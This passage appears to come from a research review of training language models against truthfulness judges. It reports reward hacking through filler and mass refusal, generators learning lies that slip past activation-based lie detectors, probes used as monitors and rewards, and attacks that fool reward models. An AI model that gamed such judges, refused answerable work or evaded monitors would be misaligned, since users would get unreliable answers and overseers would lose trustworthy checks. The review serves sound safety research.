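When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a model trained with FactGRPO said it was not sure it had any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the model mostly described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. These answers came from a run without the relevance term, but that term could have added at most 0.1.

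Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they show that answers with more filler claims earned higher rewards. Their counts are weaker evidence that training caused the filler. If filler is counted as all supported claims minus the relevant ones, FactGRPO produced about 1.1 filler claims per biography and the untrained model 1.4. On a set of everyday factual instructions, the figures are 4.4 and 4.0. This short training run therefore added little filler, even though the reward favored it. The lower win rates in Chen and colleagues' longer runs are better evidence that a generator learns to add filler.

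FAITH's one-word answers also began before reinforcement learning, in the supervised stage. That stage taught the model to imitate short reference answers to quiz questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The average was still 3 after reinforcement learning. The reward model could not correct the short answers because it accepted any prediction contained in the reference answer.

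KnowRL's refusals follow more directly from its reward. A correct answer earns a correctness reward of 2, a wrong answer earns −1, and a refusal earns 1. If the model answers correctly with probability p, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, which is more than refusing earns only when p exceeds two-thirds. In four of the reproduction runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100% of questions. In a run that followed the published recipe more closely, with supervised training first and a lower learning rate, it refused only about 0.2%.

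The released KnowRL model shows how refusals can raise measured accuracy. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Refusing was usually the better response because the original model was almost always wrong on these questions, but the higher accuracy does not mean that training added knowledge.

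FactGRPO had the opposite effect on short questions. The Llama model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions before training and 41% after. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, and wrong ones from about 15% to 53%. The supervised stage alone had nearly the same effect, so the model probably learned to attempt more questions by imitating long, informative answers. The factuality reward, which was for long answers, did not reverse this change.

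### Truth, evasion or withdrawal

The table sorts the main changes by how the answers improved their scores. It takes the claim checkers' labels at face value.

| Change | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part reward, full training | Mostly truth | More supported claims, half as many unsupported |
| Precision and detail without relevance | Truth mixed with filler | Fewer unsupported claims, but less useful answers |
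| Binary reward | Selective withdrawal | False claims and wrong answers disappeared, with few new truths |
| Factuality rated from 0 to 10 | Evasion | The generator exploited the verifier's taste in style |
| KLCF, full reward | Truth | Precision rose without a loss of recall |
| KLCF, truthfulness model alone | Withdrawal | Precision rose and recall fell sharply |
| Released FactAlign model | Truth | Fewer unsupported claims, slightly more supported |
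| Released KnowRL model | Withdrawal | Refusals replaced nearly all answers |
| FAITH on long questions | Withdrawal | One-word answers replaced explanations |
| FactGRPO on unfamiliar people | Withdrawal with filler | Accurate background replaced the biography |

The models gamed their judges mostly by writing text that was true but useless. This fits the prediction that withdrawal replaces evasion when a judge gets better at catching falsehoods but still accepts empty answers. The only clear case of evasion came in the version that replaced claim-by-claim checking with a style-based rating.

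A model could still evade the judge by leaving a false claim in its answer and diluting it with filler. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, the number of unsupported claims fell along with their share, which dilution alone cannot explain.

### Whether falsehoods fooled the checker

These results depend on the checkers, because a generator that had learned to get false claims accepted would appear in the table as more truthful. Two members of Amatya's team therefore labelled 300 claims, 50 from the untrained model and 50 from each trained one, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected.

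The 97% figure is the best direct evidence that the accepted claims were not disguised falsehoods. It comes from lightly trained models, though, and the annotators judged whether the search results supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. They agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims. With longer training, a model could also find errors in the checker that are too rare to appear in a sample of 300.

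The 65% means the checker often rejected claims that its evidence supported. If both rates held for every claim, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true support rate of about 57%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the rates exclude claims the annotators disagreed on. The automatic relevance labels had a similar bias. People confirmed 99% of the claims labelled relevant but only 55% of those labelled irrelevant, so the study probably overstates the amount of filler.

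Changing the evidence used to check claims affected scores more than changing the training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that gave long answers. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against the web, but significantly above it when checked against Wikipedia.

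A checker that makes this error penalizes an answer for including a true fact that the search fails to confirm. Obscure facts are probably penalized most often, since fewer pages mention them. A generator trained for long enough could learn to leave them out, which would raise its measured precision while making its answers less informative.

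## Experiments with detectors that read a model's internal state

A probe needs no web search, unlike a claim-checking judge. It may also be harder to evade than a text classifier, because making a false answer more convincing doesn't necessarily hide that the model represents it as false. Spam filters have no equivalent, because they have no access to what the sender knows.

### What a probe can detect

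A model can keep track of the truth while giving false answers, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a small model on logic puzzles that list some facts and rules and ask whether a goal follows from them. The model received a fixed reward for answering "yes", even without a valid proof. It received a reward for "no" only if it also listed everything that does follow and a program accepted the list. Under some reward settings, the model learned to answer "yes" to most puzzles whose right answer was "no".

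Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe to the starting model's activations. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had stopped answering honestly. It still ranked the puzzles well by their true answers, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its old threshold it put 55 to 98% of the "no" puzzles on the "yes" side. A developer would have had to reset the threshold with freshly labelled examples to catch most of the false answers. The reward did not depend on the probe, so training did not reward the models for evading it.

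A probe may also miss a kind of falsehood that its training examples did not cover. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applied a general truthfulness probe to real and invented citations written by the model Tülu-3-8B. The probe's AUC was 0.434, no better than a probe that had never learned from labels. A probe trained on citations could tell the two apart on new questions, so the activations contained information that the general probe did not detect.

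Cundy and Gleave trained their detector to detect lies, and it had an AUC of 0.993. In one example they examined by hand, it responded to more than style. Editing a lie slightly to make it true lowered the detector's estimated probability of a lie from over 0.9999 to almost zero, while a Russian translation of the lie and a version in verse both still scored above 0.999.

### When undetected lies pay

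Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when developers use such a detector to help label training data. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They used 5% of the examples for the detector, another 5% for the final test, and the rest to train the generator.

Cundy and Gleave simulated two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer the deceptive answer as long as they do not know it is a lie. Expensive labellers recognize lies, but they review only the answers that the detector flags. The simulation values an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a caught lie at −1, and these values determine how often labellers choose each answer. Labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report that labellers prefer a caught lie to the truth 5% of the time, but the paper's formula gives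 12%.

Developers might adopt this arrangement because it makes better use of expensive labels. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. By Cundy and Gleave's formulas, a cheaply trained detector that catches 80% of lies, with a false positive rate of 5%, would need about 18,000 expensive labels in total. Lying would be worth −0.4 on average. If the developer used the same 18,000 labels for random checks instead, lying would be worth about 1.5, more than telling the truth. This advantage lasts only as long as the generator does not adapt to the detector.

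The detector is used only in labelling, and it reads the activations of the original model, not those of the generator being trained. The generator can therefore evade it only by changing its text. In the on-policy version, a reward model learns from the labels, and GRPO then trains the generator against the reward model. In the off-policy version, DPO trains the generator directly on the labelled pairs. Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o judge whether the trained generators' answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched people's 91% of the time.

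On-policy training produced deceptive answers more than 85% of the time once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. Other passages in the paper put this threshold nearer 70% or 60%, so its exact position is uncertain. A generator trained against a detector with a 95% true positive rate gave deceptive answers 8% of the time, while one trained against a detector with a 57% rate did so 93% of the time. With off-policy training, deception stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse.

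The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had lied in 22% of its answers, often when the background facts included someone forcing the assistant to lie. An off-policy rate just under 25% would therefore be no improvement. But both methods began with supervised training, after which the generator seldom lied, so the rates above 85% came from the on-policy training itself.

Both methods learned from the same labelled pairs, but the on-policy generator could also explore by trying eight answers to each question. It wrote 150,000 answers in a run, about twice the number of test messages in Lowd and Meek's largest good-word attack. The off-policy generator had only one pair of answers per question, which made it hard to learn how lies that got past the detector differed from lies that didn't.

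This supports the prediction that off-policy training opens a smaller gap between a judge's score and the truth. It is better evidence than the factuality experiments because it compares the two methods directly and measures deception instead of the general usefulness of the answers.

The effect of the KL penalty depended on the detector's true positive rate. At a rate of about 70%, about 90% of answers contained undetected lies when the KL penalty weight (β) was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. With the weakest penalties, the answers also became repetitive and formulaic. At a true positive rate of about 90%, β mattered much less, and it made no significant difference in off-policy training, where deception stayed below 10% even when β was very small.

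### Did the generator learn which lies pass?

The payoffs make it possible to check whether the generators were merely taking their chances with the detector. Suppose the detector catches every lie with the same probability t, its true positive rate. Then:

average payoff of a lie = 2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth always gets a reward of 1, so lying gets a higher reward only when t is below one third. The table applies the formula to three of the trained generators.

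| Training | True positive rate | Average payoff if lies are caught at random | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |
| On-policy | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |

At a true positive rate of 57%, a generator that told lies at random would have earned less than a third of the reward for telling the truth. Lying earns more reward than telling the truth only if the detector misses more than two thirds of the lies, and this detector missed only 43% of the lies in the dataset. The generator must therefore have learned to tell lies that the detector was more likely to miss. Almost all of its answers scored below the detection threshold used in training, which confirms this.

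The reward model learned from the labellers' choices between answers rather than from the payoffs, but this barely changes the result. With the formula's figures of 73% and 12%, labellers would choose the lie over the truth more than half the time only if the true positive rate were below about 38%. The KL penalty also pulled the generator towards a starting model that seldom lied.

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments provide a useful contrast because their checker was a program that could not be fooled. In the logic puzzles, honesty should be the better strategy when the reward for an accepted list, multiplied by the model's chance of producing one, exceeds the fixed reward for "yes". They tested this rule in seven conditions, including programming and school mathematics, and no run above the break-even point ended in collapse. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because practice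 improved the model's success rate. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, lying persisted far beyond the break-even point, as expected when a generator can find the weak spots of a learned detector. The tasks and models differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Many lies that passed the detector still scored much higher than truthful answers. After training at 57%, a lower threshold could therefore have caught many of them, but it would also have produced more false positives.

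At high true positive rates, the generator may have stayed honest partly because the reward model had too few undetected lies to learn from. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model, trained on the exact payoff for each answer. When the detector caught 88% of lies, this reward model identified only about 35% of the undetected ones, and the generator lied in roughly a quarter of its answers. When the detector caught 70%, the reward model identified about 55% of the undetected lies, and the generator lied in about 90% of its answers. The detector also had to be more accurate with this reward model than with the first before the generator became honest. A generator that a detector now keeps honest could therefore learn to evade it if trained with a stronger reward model.

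The abrupt change with on-policy training fits the prediction that evasion persists until the detector is accurate enough and then drops sharply. But the true positive rate measured on a fixed set of lies did not show where the drop would come. The drop depends on how many of the generator's own lies the detector catches, and training changes those lies.

Raising the true positive rate also produces more false alarms. To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. Expensive labellers can correct those false alarms, but Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version in which every flagged answer counted as a lie. It gave similar results at true positive rates of 50 to 90%. Above 90%, deception increased again, possibly because the reward model learned more about how the detector worked from the false alarms. These results are preliminary, and much of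 the increase may come from a single run.

### Using probes to reward corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for correcting its own mistakes. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. The probes had learned from labels by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with a web search. Each round of training had four steps:

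1. The generator writes an answer.
2. One probe locates the factual claims, and another estimates which of them are false.
3. For each flagged claim, the generator decides whether to keep, correct or retract it, and writes a short follow-up.
4. A probe for corrections or one for retractions scores the follow-up, and this score provides most of the reward.

During training, all the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model. The starting model also checked that each follow-up was readable and specific, so a vague retraction received no reward.

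In the final test on 999 questions, Prasad and colleagues inserted the corrections and retractions as the generator wrote its answer. They sampled 32 versions of each and used the probes to choose among them. False claims fell by 58%. The table breaks this down using counts averaged over three random seeds. Its count of false claims includes those that Gemini labelled unsupported.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% fall |
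|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model without help from the probes | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Fewer new false claims after inserted corrections | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Claims corrected or retracted, minus true claims damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The largest part came from inserting corrections into the text, which made the model more careful or stopped it from building on an earlier mistake. Much of this needed no training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, reports that inserting the untrained model's corrections reduced new false claims by about 25%. Including the claims it resolved, the untrained model with probes reduced false claims by about 31% in total.

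The 10-point improvement does not appear to come from the model saying less. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. When Gemini compared answers from the two models for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

The corrections and retractions also improved. By Gemini's grading, the starting model properly corrected or retracted about 17% of the false claims that the probes caught, while the trained model did so for about 52% with a single attempt at each. About two thirds of these successes were retractions, which remove a falsehood without supplying the right answer.

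Because Gemini searched the web, its verdicts are a partly independent check on whether the generator had just learned to score well on the probes. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so a systematic mistake in its labels could affect both the reward and the final test. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand.

A clear side effect of training was that the model abandoned true claims when the probes wrongly flagged them. The starting model kept 29 to 44% of these claims, while the trained model kept almost none, because keeping a flagged claim earned no reward. A generator that abandons every flagged claim is only as reliable as the probe. In the final test, the probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer, and the table's last row already subtracts the resulting damage.

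### Probes compared with written verdicts

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with asking the model to judge its own corrections. The untrained model wrote 256 corrections or retractions for each flagged claim, and the researchers selected the best using either the probes or the model's own written ratings. With the probes, the selected response was successful for about 34% of the false claims the probes had caught, compared with about 22% with the written ratings. Both methods used the same model, so its activations seem to have contained information missing from its ratings. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while the model had only instructions.

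In an earlier version of the experiment, Prasad and colleagues trained a generator on such written ratings, and it made more false claims than before. They attribute this to the judge being poor at telling good corrections from bad ones. They found the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method, so the result is not a controlled comparison.

Probes are also much cheaper than checking every correction with a web search. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimated that Gemini with search would have cost about $344,000. The low cost makes probes practical for long training runs, but it also lets a developer train a model extensively against a flawed judge.

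### Why only one of the setups produced lies

Goodfire attributes the lack of evasion to the frozen copy, since the generator could not raise its reward by changing the activations that the probes read. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their generators still found lies that it missed.

The difference in rewards is a better explanation. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth, so training favored such lies whenever the generator could find them. In Prasad and colleagues' setup, a false correction that fooled the probe could earn a reward, but a true correction could earn just as much. When the generator could not produce the right answer, it could still earn up to about two thirds of the maximum by retracting the claim. The cost model described earlier predicts less evasion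 under these conditions, because honest responses earn nearly as much as successful deception, or more.

No experiment has changed only the rewards for lies and truthful answers, and the two setups differ in other ways. Cundy and Gleave's generator always had the facts it needed in the background information, while Gemma often did not know the truth. Prasad and colleagues also trained for only 360 steps and acknowledge that the generator might learn to evade the probes with further optimization. Repeating Cundy and Gleave's experiment, but rewarding undetected lies no more than the truth, would show how much the difference in reward matters.

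Developers do not always control how much a generator gains by lying, since a reward model trained on human preferences can favour confident falsehoods. Adding a probe to such a reward removes the incentive to lie only if the probe catches enough of the lies the generator learns to tell.

### How well probes work after training

Even when training improves behaviour, it could change the generator's activations enough that the old probe stops working. Prasad and colleagues tested this by using the probes to choose among 32 corrections, applying them to either the frozen copy or the trained generator. The success rates were nearly identical, so their probes still worked on the trained generator.

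*Drop the Act* (2026) reports similar stability in a different task. It used a probe to reduce reasoning that a model writes for show after settling on an answer. Such reasoning became less common, and the frozen probe separated it perfectly from genuine reasoning throughout training (AUC 1.000). This counts against the model having learned to evade the probe, although a task on which a probe scores perfectly may be unusually easy.

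Probes are more likely to become unreliable when the optimizer can directly adjust the activations they score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared this with the usual method, in which the score only determines which answers training makes more likely. In an experiment on reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task properly, direct adjustment still suppressed the hacking but made the original probe much less accurate, so monitoring the model again required a newly fitted probe. The original probe remained largely reliable when its score served only as a reward.

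In a separate experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues compared a probe on a frozen copy of the starting model with probes updated continuously during training. At the same level of usefulness, the model trained with the probe on the frozen copy produced less harmful text and was easier to monitor.

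## Experiments that retrain the judge during training

When spammers padded their messages with good words, retraining on padded spam restored the filters' accuracy, at least against the same words. A developer can try the same remedy on a judge:

1. Train the generator against the current judge.
2. Collect the generator's new answers, especially those that scored well.
3. Label these answers using a source other than the judge.
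4. Retrain the judge on the new labels together with the old ones.
5. Train the generator against the new judge, and repeat.

Only the third step adds information about truth. It can come from people, from a search for evidence or from known answers.

### Why the labels must come from outside

Suppose the judge gives a false answer a 0.9 probability of being true, and the developer uses that figure as the label. Retraining then looks for the new probability q that minimizes

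−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The minimum is at q = 0.9, so retraining does not change the judge. If the developer rounds the label up to "true", retraining pushes q towards 1 and the judge becomes more confident in its mistake. If a fact-checker labels the answer false, retraining pushes q towards 0.

A model that supplies its own reward has the same limitation. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model already gives it, so training makes the model's likely answers even more likely. This could help a model that gives the true answer 60% of the time, but it would make a model that gives a misconception 60% of the time repeat it more often.

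Reference texts give the judge outside information, though not necessarily about truth. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns to tell reference answers from generated ones while the generator learns to write answers that pass for reference answers. The trained generator wrote grant abstracts from titles alone, and people found these harder to tell from real abstracts than ones written by leading language models. Because such a judge learns what good answers look like, it may accept a false answer that resembles a good one.

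### Repeated rounds of fresh labels

Anthropic used the full loop to train an early chat assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with the model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the researchers added comparisons from the latest generators to the existing data and trained a new reward model and a new generator.

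To check that the benefit did not come simply from having more labels, the researchers compared two data sets of equal size. One contained only replies from the original model. In the other, a third of the replies came from the retrained generators. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on the mixed set.

But these labels were a poor guide to truth. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. On a separate test, a reward model trained on the earlier data made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a detailed but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. More rounds of such labels could make a reward model better at predicting what convinces people but no better at detecting falsehoods.

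Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeatedly retraining the judge helps. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model both to label answers and to measure true quality. They ran four rounds, each with fresh answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence above about 200), but in the fourth it stayed positive at those distances. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

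Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest. But a mixture of old and new labels the size of a single round did only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of the advantage seems to have come from having more data. Like the spam simulations, this result supports keeping old examples, but it is weak evidence for the prediction that old evasions return when developers discard those examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does list forgetting as a common failure of judges trained alongside a generator, and replays older answers to prevent it.

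Wolf and colleagues got the best results by returning the generator to its original state before training it against each new reward model. A generator that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes in advance

A developer can also look for evasions before the real training begins. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker to write answers that one reward model scored above average and a second scored as low as possible. Among the attacker's answers, one leading reward model gave high scores to those that only repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. According to human evaluation,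 the worse answer got the higher score in 79 to 100% of the attacks.

The researchers then retrained their own reward model on about 1,000 of the attacker's answers, each labeled as worse than an ordinary answer to the same question. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Generators trained against the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before, as measured by other models not used in training.

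Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. This supports the prediction that benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge resists evasion.

The method needs no human labels because it assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it. That assumption is reasonable for gibberish, but as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the method, like an ensemble, can miss errors that the reward models share.

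Automatic labels can also be wrong. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to flag claims that a source document does not support, and rewards a generator for unsupported claims that the detector misses. The method automatically applies the label "unsupported" to everything the generator writes, so the generator could earn reward by writing supported claims, which the detector correctly passed. This filled the training data with wrong labels.

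Yang and colleagues responded by rewarding the generator only if its claim omitted the known correct answer or named something found in neither the question nor the document. The generator then began producing refusals and empty replies, which required a separate penalty.

### Judges that learn from known answers

Mathematics avoids the labelling problem because a program can compare a solution's final answer with the known one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this to retrain a judge, which they call the verifier, on school mathematics problems. They rewarded the generator, or prover, for solutions that the verifier judged correct. These solutions had to be correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. In each round, they trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions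 from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.

Over successive rounds of retraining, new attackers needed more training to fool the verifier. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Those built with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round.

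One variant is especially close to training against a truthfulness judge, because the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data with their true labels. The prover generally took more steps to fall below 20% in later rounds, and with some of the larger verifiers it eventually no longer did so within 8,000 steps. Retraining can therefore make a judge much harder to exploit when correct labels are plentiful and very easy to get.

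People who took no part in training also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. Their accuracy on solutions from the prover rewarded only by the verifier's score did not change significantly, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to make its solutions easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss in accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution.

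*TraceForge* (2026) reports less success with a small judge. Its critic learned to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning, and a critic smaller than the generator soon relied on shortcuts. The smaller critic still scored well on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from. The results may differ from Kirchner and colleagues' because real and generated text can differ in many superficial ways, whereas the correct and incorrect solutions in their experiment came from the same provers.

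### A critic whose accusations are checked

Checking every claim in a piece of factual writing takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (2025) reduces that work by training a critic to pick the one claim in a biography that is most likely to be false. A separate program then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets the reward, and if it is true, the generator that wrote the biography does. Both then learn from the result.

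The table compares versions of this training on biographies of eight sentences by Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts in place of the Wikipedia check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Retrained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Random verdicts removed the whole benefit, which confirms that the improvement depended on the outside check. Training with the fixed critic produced the highest precision, but partly because the generator made fewer claims, including correct ones. With the retrained critic, the generator made more correct claims than it had before training.

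Late in training, about 19% of the claims the fixed critic picked out were false. This was roughly the share of false claims in the biographies as a whole, so the critic did little better than choosing at random. About 40% of the retrained critic's choices were false. *RLAC* concludes that the generator had learned to evade the fixed critic. A shortage of false claims does not easily explain the fixed critic's result, because it would have affected the retrained critic equally, and that critic still found false claims.

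With a larger generator, the method reached 88.9% precision using 76,800 checks, while checking every claim reached 86.7% using 438,949 checks. However, the same Wikipedia checker supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so a false claim that it wrongly accepted would count as true in both.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out how accurate such an outside check must be. In its model, a monitor earns 1 point for exposing a real deception and 0 for correctly reporting that there is none, and loses 1 point for any mistake. If the outside check's scores are always off by less than half a point, a correct report always earns more than a mistaken one. With an error of 0.6, a correct report of no deception could earn −0.6 and a false accusation −0.4.

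They prove that if the checker's error is below that limit and the penalty for deception is large enough, the monitor reports correctly and the generator does not deceive once neither can do better by changing its behaviour. But the limit applies to the checker's worst error on any possible text, and a generator in training may find the texts on which a learned checker is worst.

### Tests with judges kept out of training

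The table shows how far each of the main experiments tested its gains against something other than the source of its labels.

| Experiment | Rounds | New labels | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 5 | 22,000 human comparisons | None for truth; crowdworkers supplied both labels and ratings |
| Wolf and colleagues | 4 | 1,000 comparisons per round from the gold model | None; the gold model also measured quality |
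| Bukharin and colleagues | 2 | About 1,000 automatic pairs per round, using 448 extra GPU hours in total | Gains held under other models |
| Kirchner and colleagues | At least 5 | Automatic comparison with known answers | Gains held with timed human judges for the helpful prover |
| *RLAC*, biographies | At least 16 | 76,800 Wikipedia checks for the larger generator | None; the same checker scored the results |

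The gains that held up under outside judges were in general quality and school mathematics. None of these experiments retrained a judge on careful fact-checks of open-ended answers and then measured the result with an independent fact-checker.

Experiments can also test a retrained judge against a new opponent. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trained detectors of simulated influence campaigns against adapting evaders, then froze the detectors and trained new evaders against each one. The best detector missed 18 to 23% of cases, 6 to 8 percentage points more than before the new attack. A detector trained against only one kind of evader missed 31% of that kind but 64% of another.

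### Fast generators and slow fact-checkers

Spammers adapted to new Hotmail filters within a week, but a generator can adapt within a single training run. In *Cooper* (2025), a generator trained against a fixed reward model reached 58% accuracy on a mathematics test, then fell below 52% at around step 120 as its reward rose close to the maximum. Updating the reward model during training prevented this drop, and the generator finished at 58.05%. That was hardly better than its peak with the fixed reward model, so the main benefit was that the developer did not have to know when to stop training.

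Bukharin and colleagues' ordinary training runs took about 12 hours, but careful fact-checking takes much longer. Checking 2,000 new answers at 20 minutes each would take 667 hours, or most of a working week for 20 people. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $4 per answer, each round would cost $8,000. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider fresh human feedback usually infeasible for open-source developers and use a learned model instead.

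Some developers automate the search for exploits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model examines the answers that training is reinforcing and writes new criteria for penalizing suspicious patterns, without interrupting the run. This should work better for visible tricks, such as padding, than for a plausible falsehood that the language model also rates as true. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits of a large training run, with a grader that cancelled the reward for confirmed exploits. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of the model's attempts, but that figure excludes any the grader missed.

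Unlike a mail provider, a developer can also pause its opponent. Wolf et al. and Kirchner et al. both stopped training the generator while they retrained the judge. The generator cannot find new evasions during a pause, so slow fact-checking takes time and money but does not let the judge fall further behind. If the generator has already learned to exploit the judge, the developer can also return it to an earlier state.

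Pausing helps only if the checks find the evasions. A random sample of 2,000 answers would contain two examples, on average, of an evasion that occurs once in a thousand answers, but would miss it about 14% of the time. If the judge scores that evasion highly, further training could make it common before the next pause. Checking the highest-scoring answers first improves the chance of finding it.
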